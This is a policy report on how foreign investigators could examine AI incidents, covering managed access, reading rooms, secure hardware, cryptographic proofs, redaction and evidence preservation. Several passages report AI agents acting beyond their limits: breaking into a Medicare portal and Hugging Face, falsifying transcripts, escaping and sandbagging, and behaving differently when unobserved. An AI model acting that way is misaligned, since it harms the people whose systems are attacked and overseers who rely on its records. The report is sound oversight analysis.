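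A state may take measures to protect national security, but not to hide a breach of the convention. If it limits access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in some other way. For example, if it has covered a machine, it might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. Without this duty, a state could refuse to show something just by covering it. An AI developer that won't show its training data should likewise have to offer another test, such as running the investigators' search on the data and showing them the matches.

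The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has similar powers under its Additional Protocol, an agreement that supplements its ordinary inspections (model text reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice with its reasons, or as little as two hours for a place on a site it is already inspecting. It first gives the state a chance to explain any inconsistency, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

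The state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, physical security or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. These limits must not stop the agency from doing what it must to give "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. A drafter should copy this clause because it sets a minimum that negotiators can't bargain away. For AI, the minimum might be that investigators can always establish which model ran, what it did and whether the records are complete.

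States can also tell the IAEA in advance where they may want managed access. Some chemical sites go further with a facility agreement, which sets the limits of access before any inspection and lets inspectors work freely within them. Domestic law has to make such terms binding on private owners. Australia's chemical weapons law (Australian Government, 2014) has separate provisions for managed access and facility agreements. An AI developer could negotiate a facility agreement once and update it whenever it opened a new data centre.

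The success of these arrangements can depend on the escorts who accompany investigators. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells inspectors' escorts to protect the site's confidential information and to clear up doubts that arise. A developer's escorts need both instructions, because staff who are told only to protect secrets will answer as little as they can.

### What these inspections have achieved

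The nuclear rules are widely accepted. According to the IAEA, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force on 30 June 2025. An environmental sample can be as small as a smear from a surface, so it can give inspectors serious reason to seek an explanation without revealing much about the equipment nearby. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors used their access rights at three undeclared places in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at each. The IAEA has since been seeking explanations from Iran, but it could not use those access rights to make Iran provide them.

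In July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, OPCW (2025) reported that no state had ever requested a challenge inspection. States had instead asked for other missions, which the organisation calls contingency operations. So nobody knows whether the 108-hour timetable or the rules about covering equipment would work in a real dispute. States may have avoided challenge inspections partly because requesting one is also an accusation.

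Fear of losing trade secrets was also an obstacle to nuclear inspections. The United States offered to accept inspections on its territory to show that joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would not put other countries at a commercial disadvantage. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an analysis of the American version of the protocol, this offer was critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan. A state with leading AI developers could make a similar offer by admitting foreign investigators to one of its companies first.

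Krawec (2026) argues in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the nuclear system can guide the design of AI verification. The comparison is useful for procedure but weaker for evidence, because digital evidence, unlike uranium, can be copied onto a memory stick.

### Information barriers for warheads

Inspectors who want to confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead face an extreme version of this problem. A detailed radiation measurement would confirm this but would also reveal how the warhead works. Engineers have therefore built information barriers, which put a detector and a simple computer inside a sealed box. The computer checks the measurement against limits both sides have agreed on, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. It then shows a green or red light and erases the measurement.

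The owner of the warhead has to be sure that the box doesn't secretly store the data, and the inspector has to be sure that it doesn't always show green. One solution is to build several identical boxes. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and another to take apart. Both sides can also test the boxes on harmless objects whose contents they know.

The United States and Russia worked on such systems with the IAEA from the 1990s, and Britain later built a prototype with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. No arms control treaty has yet relied on these systems to count warheads.

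An information barrier, which reveals only a yes-or-no answer, would suit some questions about AI. For example, a sealed computer could check whether the stored weights match the hash that the developer registered earlier. But the two sides have to choose the question in advance, and investigators often don't know what to ask. By studying transcripts in detail, METR discovered how agents had falsified them, which a yes-or-no answer would not have revealed. Information barriers are therefore best for confirming a specific claim late in an investigation.

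### Which causes each level of access can separate

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* sorts investigations by what the investigator can access. With black-box access, investigators see only a system's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds records of how someone used the model, such as logs, system prompts and the documents it searched. White-box access adds the weights and training records. In practice, investigators often have a mixture, such as the weights without the training data.

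The table applies these levels to causes that the paper lists.

| Possible cause | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in an email or web page | Looks the same as a fault in the model | Investigators can find the instructions in the recorded input | They can also study how the model processed them |
| A false document in the system's files | Looks the same as a fault in the model | They can rerun the request without the document | Adds little |
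| Poisoned training data | They can show that the harm is systematic | They can weaken other explanations | They can link the behaviour to particular training examples |
| A hidden trigger in the model | They find it only by luck | They may notice what the harmful requests have in common | They can search the weights, without certainty |
| A switched or updated model | They see at most a version name | They can check configuration records | They can compare the weights with a known copy |
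| A model that worked as designed and still did harm | Looks much like an attack | More likely once they have excluded planted material | More likely still once they have excluded faults in training |

In the paper's example of the assistant that promotes a fraudulent product, the firm that used it finds that a suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself and that its policy checks ran as configured. The firm has medium confidence in its account. The model's provider has high confidence in tracing the behaviour to poisoned training examples. An outside regulator tests a substitute model and shows that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but can't tell whether the fault lay in the model or its inputs.

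A foreign investigator would normally start from the regulator's position. The provider's result also deserves some caution, because methods for tracing behaviour to training data are approximate and hard for others to repeat. The paper describes its workflow as an initial framework that nobody has yet tested on a collection of real cases.

The paper defines the levels by what investigators hold, but managed access lets them use evidence without holding it. If an approved program examines the weights and reports the results, foreign investigators could reach the conclusions that white-box access allows without having a copy of the weights.

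### Reading rooms on the premises

The simplest method is to let investigators read the evidence where it is stored. They leave their phones and laptops at the door and work on computers with no internet connection. They can search the files, run their own analysis and write notes, but the notes stay in the room until a reviewer clears them.

A reading room works well for transcripts, staff messages and change logs. Investigators can use them to establish the order of events, what employees knew and whether the records have gaps. This gives investigators grey-box access, or more if the room also holds training records.

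At the earlier estimate of 5 million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts contain about 6.5 billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 160 working years to read them all. Foreign investigators may want to bring their own AI model to read the transcripts, and the developer will want to erase that model afterwards, along with anything it has kept from them.

Foreign investigators should also be able to run their own searches, because a developer that runs every search for them learns what they suspect. Nuclear inspectors have to ask a plant's staff to operate it and may not do so themselves, according to the safeguards text that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints. That rule is sensible for a reactor, but searching a copy of some files doesn't put anyone in danger.

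Secrets would leak mainly through what investigators remember. Nobody can stop a skilled researcher from remembering a clever training method, so the room should contain only what the investigation needs.

Reading rooms have already worked for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. METR's team examined more than a thousand transcripts at OpenAI's offices in August 2026. But the visit was by invitation and both organisations are American, so it didn't test whether a developer would admit investigators from a rival state.

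### Queries to the preserved model

Investigators can also test the model without direct access to its weights. After the keyholders open the file, a technician checks its hash and loads it onto machines at the storage site. Investigators type prompts at a terminal and receive the model's outputs. To study an agent, they also need a copy of its tools and a replica of the network it attacked.

This is still mostly black-box access, but investigators can be sure they are testing the right model. They can measure how often the behaviour happens, compare checkpoints, or switch a safety filter off to see whether it made a difference.

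A model may behave better when it recognises a test. It may also deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists sandbagging among the open-ended challenges in evaluating models. Investigators can reduce the problem by starting the model from the full transcript of the real incident, if they have it.

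The model's answers also leak information. A model that is good at hacking may produce working attacks, and a competitor could use a few thousand detailed answers to help train a smaller model. If investigators only want to know how often the model tried to use a stolen password, the system could return a count, such as "60 of 200", and keep the text on site. Investigators should still be able to read a random sample of the answers to check the count.

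A foreign government has examined an unreleased American frontier model. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested OpenAI's o1 before its full release in December 2024, though Britain is a close ally and OpenAI agreed to the tests. METR did not get this kind of access to the internal model behind most of the July attack.

### Analysis code inside secure hardware

Some questions require a program that reads the weights or training data directly, such as whether training rewarded agents for escaping, or whether the model's internal activity changes when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. Secure hardware could run such a program without showing investigators the files. The chip encrypts the data it is processing and signs a statement identifying the program it ran.

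1. The investigators write the program and test it on a small dummy model.
2. The developer's reviewers read the code and look for anything that could smuggle out secrets. Both sides record its hash.
3. The chip loads the program and the preserved files, runs the analysis, and signs the hashes of the program, files and results.
4. A reviewer checks the results and passes them to the investigators.

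Investigators may want to keep their test questions secret so that the developer can't prepare the model for them. Harack and colleagues include transparent infrastructure with secret test content among their best practices. The developer could therefore read the whole program but not the prompts it will use.

Secure hardware could provide white-box findings if the chips are trustworthy, which is doubtful. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. For 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Chips can also leak information through their power use or the time a calculation takes.

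A foreign state may also distrust the company that made the chip or the government that can give that company orders. If a Chinese team examined an American model on American chips, the signature on the team's results would come from a system that China doesn't control.

Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An incident investigation needs far fewer chips. A 2 TB model would fit in the memory of 25 chips with 80 GB each, which would cost $750,000 at the same price, although running the model would take somewhat more chips. With so few chips, the parties could choose them carefully and guard them well.

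Programmers have published a limited system that certifies what a chip ran. But Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that the security features of current and upcoming AI chips were unlikely to be robust. A developer might use these features to reassure an ally, but they are too weak to be a rival state's only safeguard.

### Hardware that both sides have checked

The two sides could instead build a small group of computers for the investigation and divide control of it. Baker and colleagues call this a trusted cluster. The investigators supply, secure and operate the computers, so they can trust the results. The developer's side controls the room that houses the computers and limits what leaves it.

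The developer's guards would search everyone for storage devices on the way out and check what appears on the screens. They would block radio signals, perhaps by lining the room with metal, and allow one outgoing connection with a fixed data limit. If they know which tests the investigators are running, they can also predict part of the output and look for anything extra.

A trusted cluster could do everything that a single secure chip could do, without relying on the chip to protect the secret. It could rerun part of the training, or search the training data for earlier escapes. Bribery remains a risk, but developers already face that risk in their own data centres. Because the computers will have held the model's weights, the developer will insist on destroying their memory and drives after the investigation, before anyone removes the computers.

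The two sides also have to agree on a location. A data centre in a neutral country would be easier for a rival state to trust, but if the weights stay in the developer's home state, the investigators have to bring their cluster to the storage site. They would then need seals and cameras to show that nobody had interfered with it overnight.

Nobody had built such a system for rival states when these studies appeared. Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters among the infrastructure still to be built. Harack and colleagues, who propose a mutually verified data centre, judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute but could after five years of serious effort. They say only "maybe" for detecting and responding to AI emergencies after the same period. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) still discusses what new tools could do. Investigating one known model is a much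 smaller task than monitoring a country's data centres, so a cluster for incidents could be ready sooner.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof could let investigators check a calculation without trusting the computer that did it. The most useful kind, a zero-knowledge proof, shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. Your friend hides them behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether they swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ but hasn't learned which is red.

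For an AI model, the procedure would be:

1. Before any incident, the developer lodges a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights with an outside body.
2. The investigators choose a prompt.
3. The developer runs the model and calculates a proof that the fingerprinted weights produce this answer to this prompt.
4. The investigators check the proof on their own computer, which takes far less work than producing it.

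The proof reveals the answer and usually the model's general design, but not its weights. It shows that the calculation was correct, but not why the model behaved as it did. Investigators would still need a signed receipt from the day of the incident to show which model was running.

Zero-knowledge proofs still take far too long to generate for a whole investigation. In 2024, the research system zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. If the time grows in proportion to size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 19 hours per pass, and a long transcript would need many such proofs. Newer systems may be faster. For now, investigators could use proofs for a few decisive outputs of a smaller model, and rerun larger models on hardware that both sides have checked.

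### Why a size limit is not enough

A limit on how much data can leave is a cheap and effective protection for weights. Suppose investigators can take away 10 MB of results and the model is 2 TB, or 2,000,000 MB:

10 / 2,000,000 = 0.000005 = 0.0005%

If the investigators could take 10 MB every day, stealing the whole model would take almost 550 years, so even a dishonest team could not remove a useful copy this way.

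The same 10 MB limit does almost nothing to protect a training method or a password. A page of plain text takes up about 3 KB, so 10 MB holds more than 3,000 pages. The idea that gives a developer its lead might fit on one page, and a password fits on one line.

Very small outputs can also leak secrets if the investigators choose the questions. A typical encryption key is 256 bits long and a yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so a program written to steal the key could reveal all of it in 256 answers that look like ordinary test results. Reviewers have to read the program as well as its output, and the computer that runs it should not hold any keys it doesn't need.

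Someone could also hide text in numbers. If a table has 10,000 six-digit results and only the first three digits of each matter, the other three could hold about 12 KB of hidden text, or four pages. Rounding every result to three digits prevents this with little harm to the investigation.

A person therefore has to review whatever the investigators take away, and a reviewer who reads 40 pages an hour would need more than two working weeks for 10 MB of text. A better rule would allow perhaps 20 pages of text a day and require all other results to be in fixed-format tables. The reviewer should read the investigators' notes only to clear them, and should not tell the developer's lawyers what the team is working on.

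### Rules for redaction

The final report needs stricter redaction rules than the daily checks, because the public will judge the incident by it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state receives a draft within 20 days of the end of a challenge inspection. It can identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it wants to keep within the OPCW. The OPCW's staff decide which of the proposed changes to make, adopting them wherever possible. Sensitive details that do relate to the suspicion go into an appendix that the staff protect.

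Under the convention, the inspected state proposes redactions and the inspectors decide on them, whereas OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. An AI agreement should let the investigators decide, as the convention does, and give the developer a fixed time, such as ten days, to mark passages for redaction. It should also limit the grounds for redaction and specify what the report must still include.

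| Ground | What the developer can ask to remove | What the report must still state |
|---|---|---|
| Training secrets | The exact formula for rewards | Whether training rewarded the behaviour |
| Security | A live password or working attack | What kind of weakness the agents used, and whether anyone has fixed it |
| Personal data | The names of users and junior staff | Each person's role and what they knew |
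| National security | Details of a government's use of the model | That the passage concerned a government's use |

Embarrassment, legal liability and a falling share price should not be grounds for restricting access to evidence. The fact that information is not yet public should not be grounds either, since that is true of almost everything an investigator would find.

Readers also need to see where someone has changed the text. METR put paraphrases of agents' reasoning in curly brackets and opened its report with a statement about whether OpenAI had removed anything important to its conclusions. When OpenAI objected to part of one agent's self-chosen name, METR replaced that part with "[big]" and explained that the reason was intellectual property. A drafter could require a similar label for every redaction, stating the reason for it, its approximate length and whether any conclusion depends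 on it.

The parties will still sometimes disagree about whether a passage in the investigators' report reveals secrets. Before any incident, they could appoint a reviewer whom the developer's government has cleared to see secrets and the other states accept. The reviewer would read the disputed passage on site and decide within five working days whether it can be published. The investigators should leave it out of the report until then, because they can't withdraw it once it is public.

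The developer's government will probably demand the final say on national security, and may refuse to sign an agreement without it. If it gets the final say, it should have to make each objection in writing, and the report should include the number of passages it blocked. Under the convention, inspectors must assess in their report how much access and cooperation they received and how this affected their work. AI incident investigators should do the same, and no developer or government should be able to redact their assessment.

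### Vetting the investigators

These protections also depend on who is present at the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of both the requesting state and the inspected state from the inspection team. The requesting state can send an observer, who can make recommendations to the team but sees only what the inspected state allows.

If China asked to investigate an American AI developer, a ban on both nationalities would exclude American and Chinese experts, who include many of the people best able to understand the evidence. These experts could instead advise the team from outside the room, using material the reviewer has cleared.

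Under the Additional Protocol, a state has three months to reject an inspector proposed by the IAEA, and silence counts as acceptance. The state must issue inspectors' visas within a month, and the visas must be valid for at least a year. Three months is far too long after an AI incident, so states should approve a list of investigators every year. To stop a government from rejecting everyone, the agreement could let each state reject no more than a third of the names without giving reasons.

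The developer's main worry will be investigators who work for a competitor or may do so soon. Candidate investigators should declare their employers, investments and research funding. Those who see training methods could agree not to work on a competing model for two years. People in this field change jobs often, so this would be a serious sacrifice, and the body that employs them would have to pay them for it.

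A developer can also limit what each investigator learns. Two specialists might examine the training records while the rest of the team sees only their findings. In exceptional cases, the convention similarly lets a state admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. In an AI investigation, at least two people should have access, so that one can check the other's work.

Finally, investigators who break their promises of secrecy should face penalties. The Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to protect confidential information through its terms of employment and to have procedures for alleged breaches. If an investigator sells a secret after returning home, the courts in the developer's country may be unable to prosecute. Each state that puts people on the list should therefore make such a sale a crime under its own law and agree to prosecute it.

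## How governments can request evidence, and what happens when it is refused

Foreign investigators can examine evidence only if someone has preserved it in time, and the country harmed by an incident often has no authority over the people who could preserve it. Australia was in this position in September 2026, when it learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website three months earlier.

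### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an unreleased model to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency. It then turned to a Services Australia portal with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent, without an account or password, made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

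The dates below come from emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament in November, and from the Guardian's reporting as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of past runs |
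| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, and the agency tells Australia's cyber intelligence service |
| 19 September | By now the news has reached the prime minister's office |
| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time |

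OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the breach. Services Australia then took 12 days to ask its first question. If the portal kept its logs for 90 days and nobody had paused deletion, the entries for 19 June would have expired on 17 September, two days after staff confirmed the weakness and five days before they contacted OpenAI.

Those logs were the best independent check on OpenAI's account. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted to know why government systems had missed it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

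In its email, OpenAI offered a briefing and "supporting evidence". It is not publicly known whether Australia later received transcripts or only a summary of them. A better notice would list the records the company had frozen, their hashes, and how long it would keep them.

Australia's parliament had limited power over the people who knew most. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026) reported on 28 September that both companies would miss a Senate hearing. They appeared before a different committee on 6 October, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend and sent Kwon instead (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). Kwon said OpenAI had delayed telling anyone because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to give partial information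 early.

OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Its models are searching about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month. Storing that much data costs about $1 million a month at the list price for standard storage used earlier. A developer could therefore reasonably ask for more time to search its records, but it could not use the same excuse to delete them.

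Nobody has prosecuted OpenAI over the breach. The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not started a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans a new regulator that could penalise companies for notifying late or refusing independent checks of their models, and intends to introduce legislation in 2027. The government has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

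UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists six duties that the review suggested for AI companies. They include prompt notification and independent assessment of models, but not preservation of evidence. Unless the detailed standards add that duty, a company could notify Australia within a day and delete the transcripts a month later.

### Existing routes for freezing evidence abroad

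Police already have ways to stop a foreign company from deleting data while they prepare a formal request. The most widely used is in the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime. Every member runs a 24-hour contact point. Police in one country name the offence, describe the data and explain why they need it, and the other country orders whoever holds the data to keep it.

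| Route | Who can use it | What it does | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 29 | A member state, through another member | Freezes stored data connected with an offence | At least 60 days, and longer once a formal request arrives |
| Second Additional Protocol to that convention | States that have joined the protocol | Speeds up disclosure, mainly of customers' identities and connection records | Depends on the data |
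| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Judges and prosecutors in the EU | Freezes or obtains users' data directly from a service provider | 60 days, plus 30 on request, and longer once they ask for the data itself |
| US preservation letter | US federal and state authorities | Freezes records held by communications and data storage companies | 90 days, renewable once for another 90 |
| CLOUD Act agreement | Countries with a US agreement, such as Australia and the United Kingdom | Lets police send orders for users' data directly to US companies | Depends on the order |
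| UN Convention against Cybercrime | States that have joined, once 40 have ratified it | Freezes stored data in much the same way as the Budapest Convention | At least 60 days |

The formal request that follows a freeze is usually slow. The Council of Europe's cybercrime committee found in 2014 that countries typically took six to 24 months to answer one. The Second Protocol shortens this for some records. For example, a state that receives another state's order to identify a customer should serve it on the provider within 45 days, and the provider then has 20 days to comply. When someone's life or safety is in imminent danger, members can also ask for stored data through the contact points without a full request. The e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, gives a provider only ten days to hand over data, or eight hours in an emergency.

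These routes all depend on a criminal case. Australia and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention and have a CLOUD Act agreement, and few pairs of countries have closer arrangements for sharing evidence. But a request under the convention must name an offence that is being investigated or prosecuted, and the police said there was no investigation. Many AI incidents will also lack a criminal investigation at first, because nobody will know yet whether a person intended harm.

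The existing rules for requesting electronic evidence across borders also concern the wrong records. Legislators designed most of them to obtain a suspect's emails and files from a company that is not under suspicion. The CLOUD Act agreements cover data that a provider holds for its users, and they prohibit orders that target a US person, which includes companies incorporated in the United States. Australian police could therefore use Australia's agreement to get a suspect's chats with ChatGPT, but could hardly use it to get OpenAI's records of its own test. The e-Evidence Regulation has a similar gap because it covers data connected with a provider's services. A US preservation letter might reach more of OpenAI's records, but a foreign government would have to persuade an American authority to send it.

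A third problem is that the Budapest Convention only lets a state ask for data to be frozen or handed over. The treaty defines computer data broadly enough that model weights would probably qualify, so a state could have them frozen. It could then ask for a copy, but the developer's government would almost certainly refuse. The treaty has no procedure for running the model where it is stored, under the limits of managed access.

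### Laws against sending data abroad

Even a company that is willing to share evidence may need its government's permission. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. A company that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and can lose its business licence in serious cases. China's privacy law has a similar rule for personal information.

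Other countries have milder restrictions. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign court order alone does not justify sending personal data out of the EU, though an international agreement can. US law generally stops communications companies from disclosing the content of users' messages to foreign governments, which is largely why the CLOUD Act agreements exist.

These laws restrict handing data over, but none of them prevents a company from keeping it. A government can therefore promise, without amending its export rules, that its companies will preserve evidence. Giving foreign officials access is harder. If a Chinese developer let them read transcripts in a room in Beijing, that might count as providing the data, even though no file left the building. States should approve such visits in advance, since an official asked to approve one during a crisis has good reason to delay.

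### A developer in one country, servers in another and harm in a third

Suppose a developer in country A runs agents on servers that it rents in country B. One of the agents breaks into the control system of a port in country C and stops the cranes. The port's logs show only that the attack came from addresses belonging to a cloud company in B.

If all three countries belong to the Budapest Convention, C's police can open a criminal case and ask B to preserve the cloud company's records. B can then quickly disclose enough traffic data to show that the trail leads to A. C's police send A a second request, and A orders the developer to stop deleting data. By then, the developer's routine deletion may have continued for a few days. C still has no way to examine the model.

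If duties were agreed in advance, C could send one request directly to the cloud company and every large developer, listing the times and network addresses of the attack. C would not have to allege a crime. The deadlines below are suggestions, and no treaty sets them.

| Duty | Who has to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | The cloud company keeps the account's disks, network records and compute records | 4 hours after C's request |
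| Freeze | The developer keeps transcripts, weights, settings and staff messages, wherever it stores them | 4 hours after it suspects an incident or finds a match with C's request |
| Freeze | The port keeps its own logs and lodges their hashes | 24 hours after it discovers the attack |
| Notify | The developer tells the port and the authorities in A, B and C, and lists what it has frozen | 48 hours after it suspects its agents were responsible |
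| Hold | A and B back the freezes with binding orders | 72 hours after C's request |
| Hold | The developer gives transcripts to an outside custodian, and A has the weights sealed | 3 days for transcripts and 7 for weights |
| Admit | A and B let in investigators from the approved list | 10 days after C asks for access |
| Admit | A lets them test the preserved model on site | 30 days after C asks for access |

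Some of these deadlines have precedents. METR's team reached OpenAI's offices nine days after OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said it alerted the Australian state of New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Under a 48-hour deadline, Services Australia would have heard by mid-August at the latest.

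The threshold for asking a developer to preserve evidence can be low because preservation alone gives the requesting government, C, no access to it. Access reveals far more, so C should first have to supply the port's logs and list the questions its investigators will ask. If the developer disputes the request, it should keep the evidence while an agreed reviewer decides.

Country B gains little from this arrangement because it is neither the accused nor the victim, and it may worry that customers will move to a country with fewer obligations. But its duties are light, and its cooperation would be especially valuable if A refused. The cloud company's compute records could still show how many jobs the developer ran and when, and a copy of an unencrypted disk might contain part of the agent's work. The developer's duty to freeze has to cover every server it controls, so that it can't escape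 the duty by choosing a country that has not signed.

C also needs one contact point staffed around the clock. In the Medicare case, news took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. A faster warning from OpenAI would have helped much less if it had gone to the same inbox.

### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed both the next day but referred to AI rather than SI, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. Neither statement defined an incident or mentioned keeping or sharing evidence.

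The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and China said it would be in November. It is unclear whether it happened. In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were setting up a direct channel for promptly warning each other of a serious incident (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state news agency). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) still described the channel as a plan.

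Analysts expect the channel to be narrow. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would fit Triolo's example but would not count as the kind of serious harm Chan described.

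Triolo also pointed out that each government first needs a domestic rule requiring its companies to report serious incidents. Without one, officials could share through the channel only what they happened to know. The American government could not have warned anyone about the Medicare breach in June, because OpenAI did not document it until August.

The channel could still help preserve evidence with little political risk. Each warning could include a standard request that the other side preserve records for certain times and network addresses. A government that agreed would not be admitting fault or committing to share the records. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that its survival would depend on how well both sides protected sensitive information. A request limited to times and addresses would reveal very little of it.

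### Penalties for companies that refuse

A company that considers only money will refuse to produce evidence if

*F* + *W* < *D*

where *F* is the penalty for refusing, *W* is what it expects to pay in damages without the evidence, and *D* is what it expects to pay with it. Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of €40 billion. The transcripts would probably lead to damages of €3 billion, while without them the victims could prove only €0.5 billion. A fine of 3% of turnover comes to €1.2 billion. Refusing would therefore cost €1.7 billion and save the company €1.3 billion. California's maximum of $1 million for a violation would not affect the decision at all.

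A daily penalty adds up gradually. At 5% of average daily turnover, this developer would pay about €5.5 million a day, and the penalties would take almost eight months to use up the €1.3 billion. That gives a company a good reason to produce evidence it still has, but does nothing about evidence it has already destroyed.

Adverse inference, which means treating missing evidence as unfavourable to whoever should have kept it, changes *W* instead. If a court assumes that the lost transcripts would have proved the victims' case, *W* rises towards €3 billion and refusal no longer saves the company money. The US rule requires intent, but a preservation duty could justify a broader rule because the company would have known exactly which records to keep. The inference should still match the conduct. A developer that wiped one machine to stop an attack, and wrote the required note, should face no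 inference. If it carelessly let the logs expire, the court could assume that they would have counted against it on the points they would have settled. Deliberate destruction would justify extending that assumption to the whole case.

However, adverse inference helps only when someone can sue for a substantial loss. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, so a court would have had little to award. Near misses cause no loss. Fines are therefore needed for incidents that do little or no damage but show that a model is dangerous.

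An adverse inference is also not reliable evidence of the technical cause. A court may reasonably make a company pay because it lost the logs, but engineers who need to prevent a repeat still don't know whether training or a planted instruction was responsible. Investigators should therefore record the cause as unknown and leave the inference to the court.

Excluding a developer from a market can hurt it more than a fine, but only if the market is large. A developer that earned 20% of its revenue in the EU would take the threat very seriously, but one that earned 1% in the country it had harmed might leave, and hospitals and businesses there would lose a service they relied on. Banning the model involved may also be pointless, because the agents behind both the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches ran largely or entirely on models that OpenAI had not released. In such cases, a regulator would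 have to restrict the company's other products, perhaps starting with new government contracts.

Australia's cybersecurity agencies want AI companies to train models in the country because this would give the government "access and influence". Australian courts could order access to records stored on servers there. But most countries can't attract that kind of investment, and a developer could still move its most sensitive tests elsewhere.

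A government can publish a company's refusal within days and at almost no cost. Publication matters most to a company whose customers can choose other suppliers. An innocent company can have good reasons to withhold a record, so the government should also publish what investigators asked for, the reason the company gave and whether it offered another way to answer the question.

### Penalties for states that refuse

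States are much harder to penalise. No court can collect a fine from a government that won't pay, and an international court can hear a case only if the state has accepted its jurisdiction.

An international court can rely more on inference when another state holds the evidence, as the International Court of Justice did when it decided the Corfu Channel case in 1949. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The court accepted that a state in Britain's position often can't get direct proof, because the other state controls the territory, and it allowed Britain "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". It concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and found Albania responsible.

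Two other parts of the judgment favour the state that holds the evidence. Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal itself. The court also found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel without permission, even though Britain argued that it was securing evidence. A country that hacked into a foreign developer's servers to copy transcripts could expect the same ruling.

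| Measure | Against a company | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Works if it exceeds what the company saves by refusing | Nobody can enforce it |
| Adverse inference | Strong when victims can sue for large losses | Possible if a court has jurisdiction, but it needs other facts to support it |
| Loss of market access | Strong in large markets and weak in small ones | Trade restrictions hurt both sides and may look like hostility |
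| Publication | Quick and cheap, and works best where customers can switch | Often the only measure available, and easy to ignore |

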